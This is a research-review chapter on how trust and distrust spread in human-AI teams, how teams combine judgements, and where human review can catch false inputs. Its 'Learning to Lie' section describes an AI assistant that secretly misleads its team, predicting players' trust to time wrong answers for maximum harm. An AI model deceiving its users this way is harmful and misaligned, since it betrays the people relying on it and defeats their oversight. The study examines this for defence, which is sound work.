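| None | 0.50 | 0.9, once | 0.62 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.9, three times | 0.71 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.1, once | 0.38 |
| Long and mostly good (α = 18, β = 2) | 0.90 | 0.1, once | 0.85 |

A bad report lowers a newcomer's trust more than twice as much as it lowers the trust of someone with a long record, although the gap between the report and the listener's own trust is twice as wide for the second person. The second row is more worrying because the model counts each report as new experience, even though the photo analyst may have seen nothing new between the first and the third. If the reports continued, the radio analyst's trust would climb towards 0.9 even if she never used the program. Low trust in the photo analyst would only slow the climb.

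Guo, Yang and Shi tested the model on 30 people in 15 pairs. Each pair did 15 sessions with two simulated drones, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%. In each session, each person worked with one of the drones, assigned at random. At each of ten sites, they had three seconds to decide whether any of four camera views showed a threat. Afterwards they rated their own drone and told their partner the rating. Each then rated their partner and their partner's drone. Bonuses depended on the pair's performance, which gave people a reason to be honest.

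The model's typical error was 0.057 for the better drone and 0.082 for the worse one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without indirect experience, the errors rose to 0.085 and 0.107, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001 for each drone). Some people's ratings swung too widely for the model to fit. The comparison also somewhat favors the fuller model, because it had two extra weights and the researchers measured its error on the same ratings they had used to set its weights. The procedure may have encouraged people to copy, since they heard a number before giving their own.

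*Development of a Real-Time Trust/Distrust Metric Using Interactive Hybrid Cognitive Task Analysis*, by Zhou, Yin and colleagues, points out that most measures of trust are subjective and miss changes as they happen. That applies here because a rating at the end of a session can't show when someone stopped trusting a drone.

The model assumes that teammates report their trust truthfully, which is its most doubtful assumption for a team under threat. It cannot represent a member who lies about a source or an honest member misled by someone else.

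### Whose word counts

According to the model, a rating should influence a listener more when the listener trusts the person giving it. An experiment with 64 people tested a closely related idea by comparing pairs of friends with pairs of strangers. Participants did a similar threat-detection task, again over 15 sessions with two drones of differing reliability, and could accept or reject the drones' suggestions. Trust in the drones spread between partners in both kinds of pair. Friends trusted each other considerably more than strangers did, but the amount of spread did not differ significantly.

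That result doesn't fit the formula well, since the formula multiplies the effect of a rating by trust in the teammate. But 32 pairs may be too few to detect a moderate difference, so the result doesn't refute the formula. Another, simpler explanation is that someone may trust a friend to be loyal and kind without thinking that the friend is any better than a stranger at judging drones.

*You, Me, and the AI* (2025) reports a clearer effect of the teammate's perceived trustworthiness. It covers an online experiment with people who had work experience and an observational study in which participants had a financial incentive and interacted with an embodied AI. In both, a human teammate's trust in the AI strongly predicted the participant's own trust in it. The link disappeared when participants thought the teammate less trustworthy. Teammates in the observational study may have agreed simply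 because they saw the same AI do well or badly, so the experiment is better evidence that one person's trust affects another's.

In *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report similar results from interviews with 36 people who had each worked in a three-member team with an AI. In these teams, a human or AI teammate spread trust or distrust in an AI member. The interviewees' accounts suggest that people adopted the opinion more readily when the teammate spreading it seemed trustworthy. Interviews can reveal people's reasons but not the size of an effect, and people may not know what changed their minds.

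These findings could be reconciled if people filter out those they distrust but make little distinction among everyone else. They may find a stranger credible enough if they are on the same team and working for the same bonus. If so, a convoy team is hardly protected by the fact that its members know each other only slightly, and an attacker who wants to praise or discredit the map only needs to sound like an ordinary colleague. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

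The way people talk is also an unreliable sign of who trusts what. In *Less Trust, More Mirroring Words* (2025), 42 people played a resource-allocation game with an AI and an actor trained to express high, neutral or low trust. The paper treats copying words as a response to uncertainty, and its title links more copying with less trust. A radio analyst who has started using the map's names for the roads may therefore be unsure of the map.

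### Distrust between linked teams

Relief work often involves several teams, each with its own AI system. Duan et al. (2026) studied how opinions spread between such teams by linking two teams in different parts of the United States. Each team had two people and one AI, and together they flew simulated reconnaissance missions with a remotely piloted aircraft. Forty people took part, or ten pairs of teams if participants filled every human role.

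*If They Didn't Even Trust Their AI Teammate, I Wasn't Going To* found that distrust of the AI spread more easily than trust, both within a team and between the two teams. Within a team, people formed their opinion of the AI mainly by working with it, while word of mouth mattered more between teams, especially when it was negative. The paper's title quotes a participant.

This pattern fits the arithmetic above, in which trust changes most for a listener with no experience of the source. In the model, distrust spreads more easily than trust if *f̂* is larger than *ŝ*. With *f̂* doubled to 4, hearing a rating of 0.1 would lower a newcomer's trust from 0.50 to 0.30, while hearing 0.9 would raise it only to 0.62.

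People in the linked teams also favoured their own side when judging whoever spread the opinion. A sound warning from the other team may therefore meet resistance because of its source, as when the frigate's more accurate view of the airliner failed to change minds on the Vincennes. Bad word of mouth still influenced them, however, so being wary of outsiders was not the same as checking what they said.

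The effect of contagion on a team's performance is less clear. Wen Duan's CV lists a related paper, still under review, called *(Dis)Trust Contagion Without Performance Contagion*. The title suggests that trust or distrust can spread through a team without changing the team's performance, which would be another case where trust and reliance diverge.

Distrust can spread from one AI system to another as well as from person to person. Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026) contrasts the theory that people see several AI agents as parts of a single system, so that one agent's failure lowers trust in the others, with the theory that people judge each agent separately. The study looked for both patterns, and for a third in which people trust one agent more by contrast with another. A convoy team that treats its tools as a single system might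 stop using a good photo-reading program because the bridge sensor had failed.

AI systems also seem to lose trust more easily than people do. In *Should I Rely on You or the AI?* (Chung and Yang, 2026), leaders worked with human and AI teammates that varied in ability and integrity. Leaders' trust in humans stayed fairly stable, but their trust in AI agents fell when the agents lacked either quality, especially integrity. Leaders gave people a baseline of trust for being adaptable but judged agents mainly on efficiency and obedience. On this evidence, a rumour that someone has tampered with the map would probably reduce trust in it more than a report that it got a bridge wrong, even though the report is much easier to check.

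### An AI that turns against its team

Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, studied what happens when an AI tries to mislead its own team. They had 75 university students, in 25 teams of three, play 25 rounds of trivia with an AI assistant. In each round, the team picked a difficulty level and each person answered alone. The AI's answer then appeared, the three talked, and each divided "influence points" among the three people and the AI. The team scored the points it had placed on whoever was right. After every round, players saw the correct answer and their score.

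The points measure how much influence each player gives the AI and each person, and the team loses the points given to whoever is wrong, person or AI. Suppose each of three players has 100 points and gives 40 to the AI and 20 to each person, including themselves. If only the best player is right, the team scores 3 × 20 = 60 out of 300.

In the first ten rounds, the AI was right 75% of the time, while the players' accuracy ranged from 55% on easy questions to 36% on hard ones, so relying on the AI was sensible. In an exchange from round four printed in the paper, two players had chosen Berkshire, while the third player and the AI had chosen Hertfordshire. One of the Berkshire players then guessed Hertfordshire "only because AI" had said so, and the other, who had been wavering, leaned the same way.

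From round 11, the AI secretly worked against the team. It predicted how players would respond and used those predictions to time its wrong answers to do the most harm while keeping enough trust that players would still listen. One version predicted trust with a model like Guo and Yang's, which counts successes and failures. The other used a small neural network that the researchers had trained on earlier data from players.

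| How the AI forecast trust | Teams | Fall in average score | p, compared with the first ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting successes and failures | 12 | 15% | 0.12 |
| Neural network | 13 | 24% | Below 0.01 |

The percentages come from a summary of *Learning to Lie* (2026), the later conference version. Only the second fall is statistically significant. The difference between the two attacks is also significant (p < 0.05). The first attack may also have done harm, but 12 teams were too few to confirm it.

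The experiment compared each team's later rounds with its first ten. Harder questions are unlikely to explain the fall, since 47% of questions were hard before the change and 49% after it. But no team played all 25 rounds with an honest AI, and none had an AI that became less accurate at random. Some of the loss would have happened with any assistant that got worse, and the experiment can't separate that from the effect of well-timed deception.

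### Too late, and towards nobody in particular

Players noticed the neural-network attack and gave steadily fewer points to the AI's answers as the rounds went by (p < 0.001 for the downward slope). Musaffar and colleagues describe this as quick learning but conclude that it came too late, after significant harm. These descriptions are consistent because a team can begin to doubt the AI within a few rounds and still have lost those rounds.

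The points taken from the AI did not go to the people most likely to be right. Support for the best and worst players' answers hardly changed in either condition. In the example above, if each player moves 30 points away from the AI and spreads them equally, the best player ends up with 30 points from each of them and the team scores 90. If all 30 go to the best player, the team scores 150. A team that distrusts the AI recovers only part of the available points unless it also knows whom else to believe.

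Musaffar and colleagues suggest several reasons. People may be slow to judge each other, the AI's tactics may have affected the best player's standing, or the players may have been too alike to rank. Over ten questions, a player who gets half of them right on average has only a 59% chance of finishing ahead of one who gets 40% right, and a 25% chance of finishing behind. A team that ranked similar players on so few questions would often pick the wrong one. Another possible explanation, based on Chung and Yang's finding that trust in people stays stable, is that players revised their opinion of the AI but not of each other.

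The attack also depended on forecasting the players' behaviour, so the results provide some evidence about models of trust. In the 2025 version of the paper, the model that counted successes and failures predicted how players divided points less accurately than a rule that gave everyone equal weight. In the later version, Musaffar and colleagues (2026) report that a model based on cognitive psychology does "not lag too far behind" the neural network. Counting models fit people's stated trust in drones well, but their mixed record here is a reason not to assume that they also predict what people do in a team.

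Players gave the AI more weight on harder questions, where they knew least. The same could happen in the convoy team, where the commander would rely on the map most at night and in places that nobody has visited.

Musaffar and colleagues then gave the record of each game to several language models and asked them to divide the points. They tested only GPT-4o mini both with and without the players' conversations, and it scored higher with them. A longer track record made little difference. The conversations must have contained clues about who was right that a list of past successes lacked, such as how sure somebody sounded or why they had chosen an answer. The attack lowered every model's score too. The two models that reasoned step by step lost the most, partly because they had the highest scores without the attack. All of these models are now old, so the result shows only that having an AI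 divide the points doesn't guarantee protection against the attack.

The setting limits how far these findings apply to the convoy. The players were students answering trivia questions with nothing serious at stake, and they learned the correct answers after every round. Musaffar and colleagues believe their attack would be largely ineffective in the real world because it needs accurate and immediate information about who was right. But defenders need that information too. A commander may not learn for days that the map was wrong, or may never learn it if the convoy took the other road, so the slow decline in trust that eventually helped the students might never begin. Late feedback also makes it harder to tell who was at fault. In an experiment with delayed outcomes and several AI agents, people often failed to identify the actions that had caused a failure and blamed the wrong agent.

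### Fast warnings and false rumours

If teams are too slow to lose trust in a bad source, the natural remedy is to pass on warnings quickly. The linked-team experiment suggests that this would work, because distrust spreads easily. But distrust would spread just as easily when the source was sound, so an armed group that couldn't corrupt the map might instead try to persuade everyone that it had.

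How much this matters depends on how many warnings are true. Suppose a fault or an attacker corrupts the map in 20 of 1,000 shifts, and someone gives a warning in 18 of those 20. Members also raise false alarms in 5% of the other 980 shifts, which is 49. Now suppose the armed group plants 200 further rumours during shifts when the map is fine. The last column shows what happens if the team acts only on warnings that pass a check, where the check passes nine in ten true warnings and one in ten false ones:

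| | True warnings | False warnings | Share that are true | Share that are true after a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planted rumours | 18 | 49 | 27% | 77% |
| 200 planted rumours | 18 | 249 | 7% | 39% |

A team that drops the map at every warning avoids a corrupted map in 18 shifts but gives up a good one in 49. This is worthwhile if following a corrupted map is at least about three times as harmful as working a shift without a good one (49/18), which is plausible when trucks could end up in the river. With planted rumours, the team works without its map in 267 shifts instead of 67, although the map is sound in 249 of them, and following a corrupted map would have to be about 14 times as harmful to justify this. The check removes nine-tenths of the false warnings, but also about two of the 18 true ones.

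The commander can check a warning only if it makes specific claims. "Nobody should trust the map today" is a rating, much like the numbers that the drone pairs exchanged, and the commander can accept or reject it based mainly on who said it. A more useful warning is "The reading for the north bridge hasn't changed since three, and the river has risen. I saw this on the map myself. I haven't looked at the hill roads." Anyone with the map open can confirm that in a few seconds.

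Passing on the evidence with the rating, including where the warning came from, also lets the commander see when two warnings rest on one observation. The warning about the frozen reading covers only one bridge, so nobody has a reason to stop using the drone photographs or the rest of the map. It also describes what the map did without guessing at sabotage, which matters if people react more strongly to doubts about integrity than to doubts about ability.

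Favorable reports about a source need the same treatment, because praise also spreads, though less easily. "The map has been fine all week" might mean that somebody checked it against photographs every day, or only that nobody looked for mistakes.

The studies support this advice only indirectly, because none of them compared teams that shared ratings alone with teams that also shared evidence. The best support is that conversations helped a language model divide the points, and that distrust spread by word of mouth to people who had not worked with the AI. Evidence takes longer to share than a rating, an attacker can forge it, and listeners who trust the speaker may not look at it. A small change to the drone experiment would test the advice directly. Half of the pairs could exchange only ratings while the others added one example of what their drone got right or wrong, and the researchers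 could occasionally insert a false rating to see which pairs caught it.

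## Choosing how the team combines its members' judgements

Even when every warning comes with its evidence, members can disagree about what that evidence means. The convoy can take only one road, so the team needs a rule for turning several opinions into one decision. Often the rule is unspoken, such as letting the most senior person decide or talking until nobody objects. Some of the evidence on these rules comes from groups that talked, and the rest comes from individuals who never met, whose answers researchers combined afterwards.

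| Rule | How the team decides | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Each member has one vote | Members are usually right, and their errors are independent |
| Confidence weighting | Surer members count for more | Surer members are more often right, and no shared cue has made them all sure |
| Weighting by record | Members with a better record count for more | Past accuracy applies to this case, and errors are independent |
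| Discussion to consensus | Members talk until they agree | Members formed their views separately, and can recognise a good argument when they hear one |
| A leader who weighs advice | One person hears the others and decides | The leader knows how good each adviser is on this question, and which advisers share a source |

### What independence is worth

Suppose three members are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. The chance that all three are right is 0.8³ = 0.512, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. A majority vote is therefore right 89.6% of the time.

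Suppose all three members see the same false cue, and it cuts each one's accuracy to 43.5%, as in the drone experiment described below. Even if their errors are otherwise independent, the majority is right in only 0.435³ + 3 × 0.435² × 0.565 = 40.3% of cases. A majority vote is more accurate than a single member when members are usually right, but less accurate when they are usually wrong, and adding people strengthens both effects. With eight voters and a coin toss for ties, the majority is right in 96.7% of cases without the false cue and 36.0% with it.

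A team's average record can hide this problem. If the cue is false in one case in ten, and members are right 84.1% of the time when it is true and 43.5% when it is false, their average accuracy is 80%. The majority would be right in 87.9% of all cases, less than two percentage points below the figure for fully independent members. But it would be wrong in about six of every ten cases with a false cue.

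People can also make the same error without receiving a false report. In *Decision Making in Teams*, Ilgen, Major and colleagues describe two pilots going through a checklist on a runway in a blinding snowstorm. One read out "De-icer?" and the other answered "off". Both flew almost entirely in the south-eastern United States, where "off" is normally correct, so they had the same habit and neither noticed the mistake.

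*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using an AI's judgement on ten existing datasets, covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. In one, a person saw the AI's advice and then decided. In the other, a person and the AI judged separately and a second person settled any disagreement, which gives the same answer as a majority vote among the three. Judging separately was more accurate on all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

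When the AI was wrong, however, separate judgements were about 12 points less accurate than advice. People who saw wrong advice that contradicted them kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, whereas the second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, rejected it only 47% of the time. Hiding the AI's answer removes one cause of shared errors, but the cases the AI got wrong were presumably hard for people too. Separate judgements were still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases, and in those cases they were about 10 points more accurate than advice. On these figures, the advantage would disappear if the AI were wrong in about 47% of cases (10.4/(10.4 + 11.9)).

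### Weighting by record, and the leader's job

Equal votes waste information when members differ in ability. If one member is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 79.2% of the time, so the team would do better to follow the best member. Weighting each member's vote by their past accuracy fixes this. A judgement from a member who is right 80% of the time counts as odds of 4 to 1 in its favour, and the odds from independent members multiply.

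A fixed formula can mislead the team when the source with the best record has failed. The convoy's map is right 98% of the time, which gives it odds of 49 to 1. If two people who are each right 80% of the time say that the bridge is out, their combined odds are only 16 to 1, so the formula favours the map. Three such people would outweigh it, at 64 to 1. The formula keeps giving the map's reading the most weight even after the sensor has frozen, when it should get none.

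A leader can change the weights for a particular case. The best-known theory of how leaders do this came from research for the US Navy in the early 1990s. Ilgen and colleagues adapted a model of individual judgement in which a person gives each clue a weight and decides well if the weights match how well the clues predict the truth. In a team with a leader, the members' recommendations are the clues.

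Hollenbeck, Ilgen and colleagues (1995), in *Multilevel Theory of Team Decision Making*, developed this into a theory with three main team-level quantities. *Team informity* is how much of the relevant information the members have. *Staff validity* is how well their recommendations predict the right decision. *Hierarchical sensitivity* is how close the leader comes to giving each member the right weight. Kang (2015), in *A proposed improvement to the multilevel theory for hierarchical decision-making teams*, proposed a revised set of quantities based on the members' predictive value and the leader's weighting.

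The theory has done well in tests on all-human teams. In *Extending the multilevel theory of team decision making* (Hollenbeck, Ilgen and colleagues, 1998), 380 people in 95 four-person teams worked on a simulated naval command task, and the theory's quantities accounted for over half of the variance in how accurately teams decided. The task had no adversary, but the theory helps show where a deceived team went wrong. If nobody has a picture of the broken span, the team lacks information. If the photo analyst has one and misreads it, the analyst's recommendation is poor. If the photo analyst reports the damage and the commander still follows the map, the commander has given the analyst's report too little weight, and collecting more images won't fix that.

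Leaders weigh AI advisers better when they know how those advisers differ. In Narayanan and Feigh's experiment, a leader had to place food and a generator in a storm-struck city. Two AI agents each condensed the same data on flooding and no-go areas into a map, and in some conditions the maps conflicted. People who knew about the inconsistency made better decisions over time, without taking longer, and judged more accurately which agent was more competent. People without that knowledge were more vigilant, so making leaders feel well informed may also make them less vigilant.

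### A drone team misled by its own AI

The most direct test of these rules under deception is *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, a November 2025 study by researchers at Queen's University Belfast, the University of Essex and Liverpool John Moores University, funded by the UK's defence research laboratory. Seventeen people with an average age of 24 wore virtual-reality headsets and looked down on a landscape from a simulated drone. Each person did 300 trials, in which an object appeared inside a frame that was red if the AI classified the object as a target and blue if it did not. People had 2.5 seconds to press a button for "target" or "non-target", then rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They knew that the AI was imperfect and that the decision was theirs.

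Half of the trials took place in midday light and the other half in dim light with a low sun, which made people slower and less accurate. The results below come from the dim trials, where the researchers expected a misleading AI to do the most harm.

The researchers formed the teams afterwards on a computer. They took every possible set of two, four, six or eight of the 17 people, including 24,310 sets of eight, and combined the members' answers to each trial. Team members never spoke to each other.

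One rule used brain activity instead of the buttons people pressed. Participants wore a cap with 32 electrodes, and a program trained separately for each person made a guess from the signals around the moment the frame appeared. The rule then combined these guesses into the team's decision, weighting each by the program's confidence.

| Eight-person teams, dim light | False cues | All cues |
|---|---|---|
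| Majority vote | 42.6% | 89.4% |
| Weighting by stated confidence | 54.4% | 91.1% |
| Weighting by brain signals | 68.3% | 91.4% |
| Stated confidence and brain signals together | 63.2% | 93.3% |
| Average individual | 43.5% | 84.5% |
| Best individual, chosen in hindsight | 82.6% | 91.0% |

With correct cues, majority voting was right 99.0% of the time. With false cues, it did worse than chance, but so did the average individual, who was right 43.5% of the time. Voting failed because most voters were already wrong, and it added little error of its own. If eight people each had a 43.5% chance of being right and erred independently, their majority vote would have been right 36.0% of the time. The actual result was closer to the individual average, which suggests that people tended to be wrong on the same trials.

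Weighting members' judgements by their confidence helped somewhat, but confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. When the cues were false, even people who were very sure of their answer were right only about 58% of the time.

The best individual beat every rule when the cues were false, but a team can't use this result directly because the researchers identified that person by looking at the answers. The published averages imply that about 17% of the cues were false, or around 25 per person in the dim half. If all eight members had been equally susceptible, the highest score by luck would have been about 58%. The best individual scored 82.6%, so some people did resist the false cues better than others, and a team that identified them beforehand could give their judgements more weight.

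The brain-signal result needs more caution. The researchers predicted that this rule would beat the best individual, but it did not. They also seem to have applied each trained program to all of a person's trials, including some it had learned from, which could make the 68.3% figure too high. Their more than 11 million simulated team decisions all reused the answers of 17 people, so the very small p-values do not show that the results would hold for other people.

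### Fast cues and slow cues

A follow-up in May 2026, *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, compared two versions of the AI in dim light. One coloured the frame immediately and was 78% reliable. The other waited roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was 90% reliable. Its team rule gave more weight to people who answered faster.

| | Fast AI | Slow AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average individual, correct cues | 87.1% | 90.3% |
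| Eight-person team, correct cues | 99.0% | 100% |
| Average individual, false cues | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| Eight-person team, false cues | 74.1% | 100% |

The researchers explain this result by suggesting that the delay let people form their own impression before the AI contradicted it. This is plausible, especially since we might otherwise expect people to follow the more reliable AI more readily. But speed and reliability changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

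The team scores are also surprisingly high. If eight people voted independently with equal weight and each was right 61.1% of the time, the team would be right about 73% of the time, not 100%. Either answer speed was a remarkably good sign of who was right, or trials were counted differently for individuals and teams, for example with missed responses treated as errors only for individuals. Both drone papers describe 17 participants with the same age and sex breakdown, so the follow-up may not have tested new people. The perfect score against false cues is too uncertain to plan around until someone repeats the result.

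A commander is unlikely to ask analysts to wear electrode caps. Having them record an answer before the AI's label appears might bring some of the same benefit, but neither drone study tested this.

### How many false cues a team can tolerate

Whether the AI helps overall depends on how often its cues are false. If *f* is that share, the eight-person majority in the first drone study is right with probability

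accuracy = 99.0% × (1 − *f*) + 42.6% × *f*

The study had no condition without an AI, so the comparison needs an assumed baseline. Suppose the same team would be right 85% of the time with no cues at all:

| Share of cues that are false | Majority vote with the AI | Gain or loss against 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.0% | +14.0 |
| 10% | 93.4% | +8.4 |
| 17% (about the study's share) | 89.4% | +4.4 |
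| 25% | 84.9% | −0.1 |
| 40% | 76.4% | −8.6 |

The AI stops helping when about a quarter of its cues are false. This break-even point depends heavily on how often the team would be right without the AI. It is 16% for a team that would be right 90% of the time and 43% for one that would be right 75% of the time. Skilled teams therefore have less reason than weak teams to tolerate an unreliable AI. The calculation assumes that people trust the AI equally however often it misleads them, which is unlikely if they learn how their decisions turned out.

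The relevant figure is the share of false cues in the decisions that matter, so if an attacker corrupts two of every five life-or-death answers, the team is in the bottom row for those decisions.

### Do groups resist bad advice better than individuals?

The drone teams could not talk. Two experiments let people discuss an AI's advice, and they point in opposite directions.

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, asked online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, with advice from COMPAS, an algorithm that US courts have used. Ninety-three people worked alone. Another 233 formed 92 groups of two or three and talked in a chatroom until they agreed. Groups followed the algorithm more often than individuals did, both when it was wrong (68% of cases compared with 53%) and when it was right (76% compared with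 63%). These effects largely cancelled out, and accuracy did not differ significantly (57.8% for groups and 55.3% for individuals).

Calculated from these averages, *d*′, which measures how well people tell good advice from bad, was 0.24 for groups and 0.26 for individuals. Talking made people more willing to follow the algorithm but no better at spotting its mistakes. This may be partly because some groups used the algorithm to settle arguments. In the chat logs, one member wrote, "Since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." Breaking ties this way lets the AI decide the cases where people have doubts.

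Natali, Marconi and colleagues found less automation bias in groups than in individuals (*Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*). Forty-six students solved 19 logic puzzles, either alone or in teams of four, with help from a simulated chatbot that got 13 right. Everyone first gave a private answer. In their final answers, the teams got 75% to 79% of the puzzles right, compared with 69% for individuals with the same AI and 68% for the AI alone.

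| | Chiang and colleagues | Natali and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Predicting whether someone will reoffend | Logic puzzles |
| Can members prove an answer? | No | Often |
| Private answers before advice | No | Yes |
| Setting | Online chat | Face to face |
| Groups | 92 | Six, according to the text |
| What counts as being misled | Ending up with the AI's wrong answer | Giving up a right answer for the AI's wrong one |

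The task is probably an important part of the explanation. Ilgen and colleagues describe older experiments in which groups took a difficult vocabulary test. Once someone proposed the correct answer, the group usually agreed on it, a pattern researchers call "truth wins". A member who has solved a logic puzzle can similarly show the others why the chatbot is wrong, but members of a chatroom who are predicting whether a stranger will stay out of prison can't prove their answer to each other.

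The private answers may also have helped by giving each student a position to defend. But they make the two results hard to compare, because the 68% that Chiang and colleagues found includes errors that people would have made without the algorithm.

The evidence from Chiang and colleagues comes from a larger sample. Natali and colleagues reported six teams, although their error counts fit seven, and the teams did not beat the AI alone by a statistically significant margin. Natali and colleagues also compared teams that talked before seeing the advice with teams that saw it first. The teams that talked first showed less automation bias but were more inclined to reject good advice, and they scored about four points lower. They had only one minute to consider the advice, while the other teams had two, so the shorter time may explain the difference.

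The convoy team faces both kinds of task. Deciding whether the bridge span is missing is closer to solving a puzzle, because a clear photograph should persuade everyone. Discussion is a reasonable safeguard there as long as someone mentions the photograph, but groups often fail to discuss a fact that only one member has. Deciding whether the armed group will attack the south road is closer to predicting a crime, so the commander should be wary of a consensus that formed around the AI's forecast.

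### Adding more AI advisers

One way to guard against a wrong AI is to ask several. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AI advisers. Each person made 50 predictions about people's incomes, reoffending or interest in a second date. Every adviser was right 70% of the time and explained its answers in ordinary language.

Three advisers led to better decisions than one on two of the three tasks. Accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task, and the median rose from 64% to 68% on the dating task. There was no significant difference on the reoffending task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. By contrast, if advisers were independent and each 70% accurate, their majority vote would be right 78.4% of the time with three advisers and 83.7% with five.

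People responded strongly to agreement among the advisers. These are the results with three of them:

| Task | Kept their own right answer against a wrong panel: unanimous | Same, panel split two to one |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenting adviser made people much more likely to keep a correct answer, but also slower to accept the majority's advice when it was right. With five advisers, one dissenter made people less likely to switch to the majority's answer on the reoffending and dating tasks. When the advisers split three to two, people were no more accurate than before they saw any advice. Giving the advisers names, faces and a chatty style did not affect accuracy.

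A unanimous panel is good evidence only if its members could have disagreed. The advisers in this experiment were variations of one model that had learned from the same 500 cases. Five AI systems reading the same frozen sensor would all report that the bridge is open, and the commander would probably find them more convincing than one. Giving one of them different evidence, such as the drone photographs, would be better than adding a sixth that reads the map. An artificial dissenter that objects to everything would be less useful, since people would soon learn to ignore it.

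### A guide to choosing a rule

No experiment has compared all five rules in real teams under attack, so this guide combines the results above with the arithmetic. The choice of rule depends on what might be wrong and how much time the team has.

| What the team suspects | Seconds to decide | Minutes or longer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular, and members have separate evidence | Majority vote without discussion | Private votes, then discussion of any disagreement |
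| Several members rely on one source that may be wrong | Follow a member with separate evidence. If there is none, take the option that does least harm if the source is wrong | Set the source aside, get new evidence and let the leader decide |
| One member or AI system may be compromised, but nobody knows which | Equal votes, so that no single member can decide the outcome | The leader checks what each recommendation rests on before weighing it |
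| Important facts are scattered among members | Follow the member responsible for that question | Members write down their facts and answers separately, then discuss the facts before the options |

The table leaves out weighting by track record because that method suits routine work, where results come back quickly and nobody is interfering with the sources. A team that uses it should limit how much weight any one source can have. Members' confidence is more useful for prompting questions than for weighting their judgements. If the photo analyst is 60% sure and has looked at the bridge, while the radio analyst is 95% sure because of the map, the commander learns more by asking each of them why than by averaging the two figures.

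Before the mission, the team should agree on a rule for combining judgements and on who can switch to another rule. Otherwise people may argue for whichever rule favours the road they already prefer, and a team in a hurry may let the AI break the tie.

At six in the morning, the convoy team would probably vote three to one for the north bridge. The AI system, the commander and the radio analyst would vote for it because of the map, and the photo analyst would vote against it. If the team counted sources instead of members, the result would be a one-to-one tie. The three votes for the bridge all depend on one sensor that last gave a true reading at three o'clock, and the vote against depends on a photograph taken at five.

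## Placing human review where it can catch a false input

The two sources disagree about the north bridge, so the commander has to decide. The AI system's screen shows "North route recommended, bridge open, arrival by noon" above two buttons, *approve* and *reject*. Nothing moves until a person agrees, so this is a human-in-the-loop system. But everything on the screen comes from the frozen sensor. The commander can confirm that the recommendation follows from the sensor's reading, but can't tell from the screen that the reading is wrong.

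A summary can hide even more. If a villager's warning had reached the AI system as a text message and the system had rated it unreliable, the summary might leave it out, and the commander would then review the conclusion without the one piece of evidence against it.

Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), at the US Army's research laboratory, take it as a basic premise that pressing a button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, is not enough for meaningful human control. Most of the evidence on what would be enough comes from experiments on individuals and from recombining their answers on a computer. There is also a recent case from a war, though much about it is still unknown.

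### The Minab school strike

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. A strike during the war hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed about 120 children. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

Information about the cause comes from the press. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) covers reports, citing US officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. It reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time.

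Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in this strike. Both companies have an interest in whether their software is blamed, and neither statement explains how the school became a target.

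If the press reports and Amodei's description of the process are both right, a person made the final decision using outdated information. Each reported cause would then call for a different remedy. Outdated intelligence is a problem with what the reviewer could see, while ignored warnings suggest that someone recognized the error but could not stop the strike. The pace alone doesn't show whether reviewers had enough time, because that also depends on how many there were. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but 50 reviewers working in parallel around the clock could have spent 72 minutes on each.

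Such mistakes also happen without AI. Madison and colleagues describe the 2015 American bombing of a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. They attribute it to inadequate intelligence, poor communication and a failure to positively identify the target before striking.

### What a reviewer needs

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce risk. They judge it by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, so having a person approve every decision does not count as success. They also warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to do it.

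For a team that may receive false inputs, five conditions matter most. A leader can check each of them before the mission:

| The reviewer needs | How to check |
|---|---|
| An independent source | Trace everything on the reviewer's screen back to its origin, and see what would be left if the AI's inputs were wrong |
| Time | Time one full check, including the phone call, and multiply by the number of approvals in a shift |
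| Skill | Have the reviewer judge some old cases with the AI switched off, and score the answers |
| Authority to stop | Find the last time somebody stopped a decision, and ask what happened to them afterwards |
| Feedback | Pick ten past approvals and ask the reviewer how each one turned out |

**An independent source** comes first because without one, reviewers can't detect a false input even when the other four conditions are met. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions, extra patient information that the AI did not have, or both. The AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but the extra information did.

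The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as statistically independent of what they had seen themselves. Treating related evidence as independent also seems to have misled the Arup clerk, who saw several familiar faces on one video call.

Reviewers can lose skill while the AI is performing well. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out that people stay competent to oversee a task by practising it, and the AI now does the work that gave them that practice. A photo analyst who has spent a year only confirming the AI's labels may no longer be able to recognise a broken span without them.

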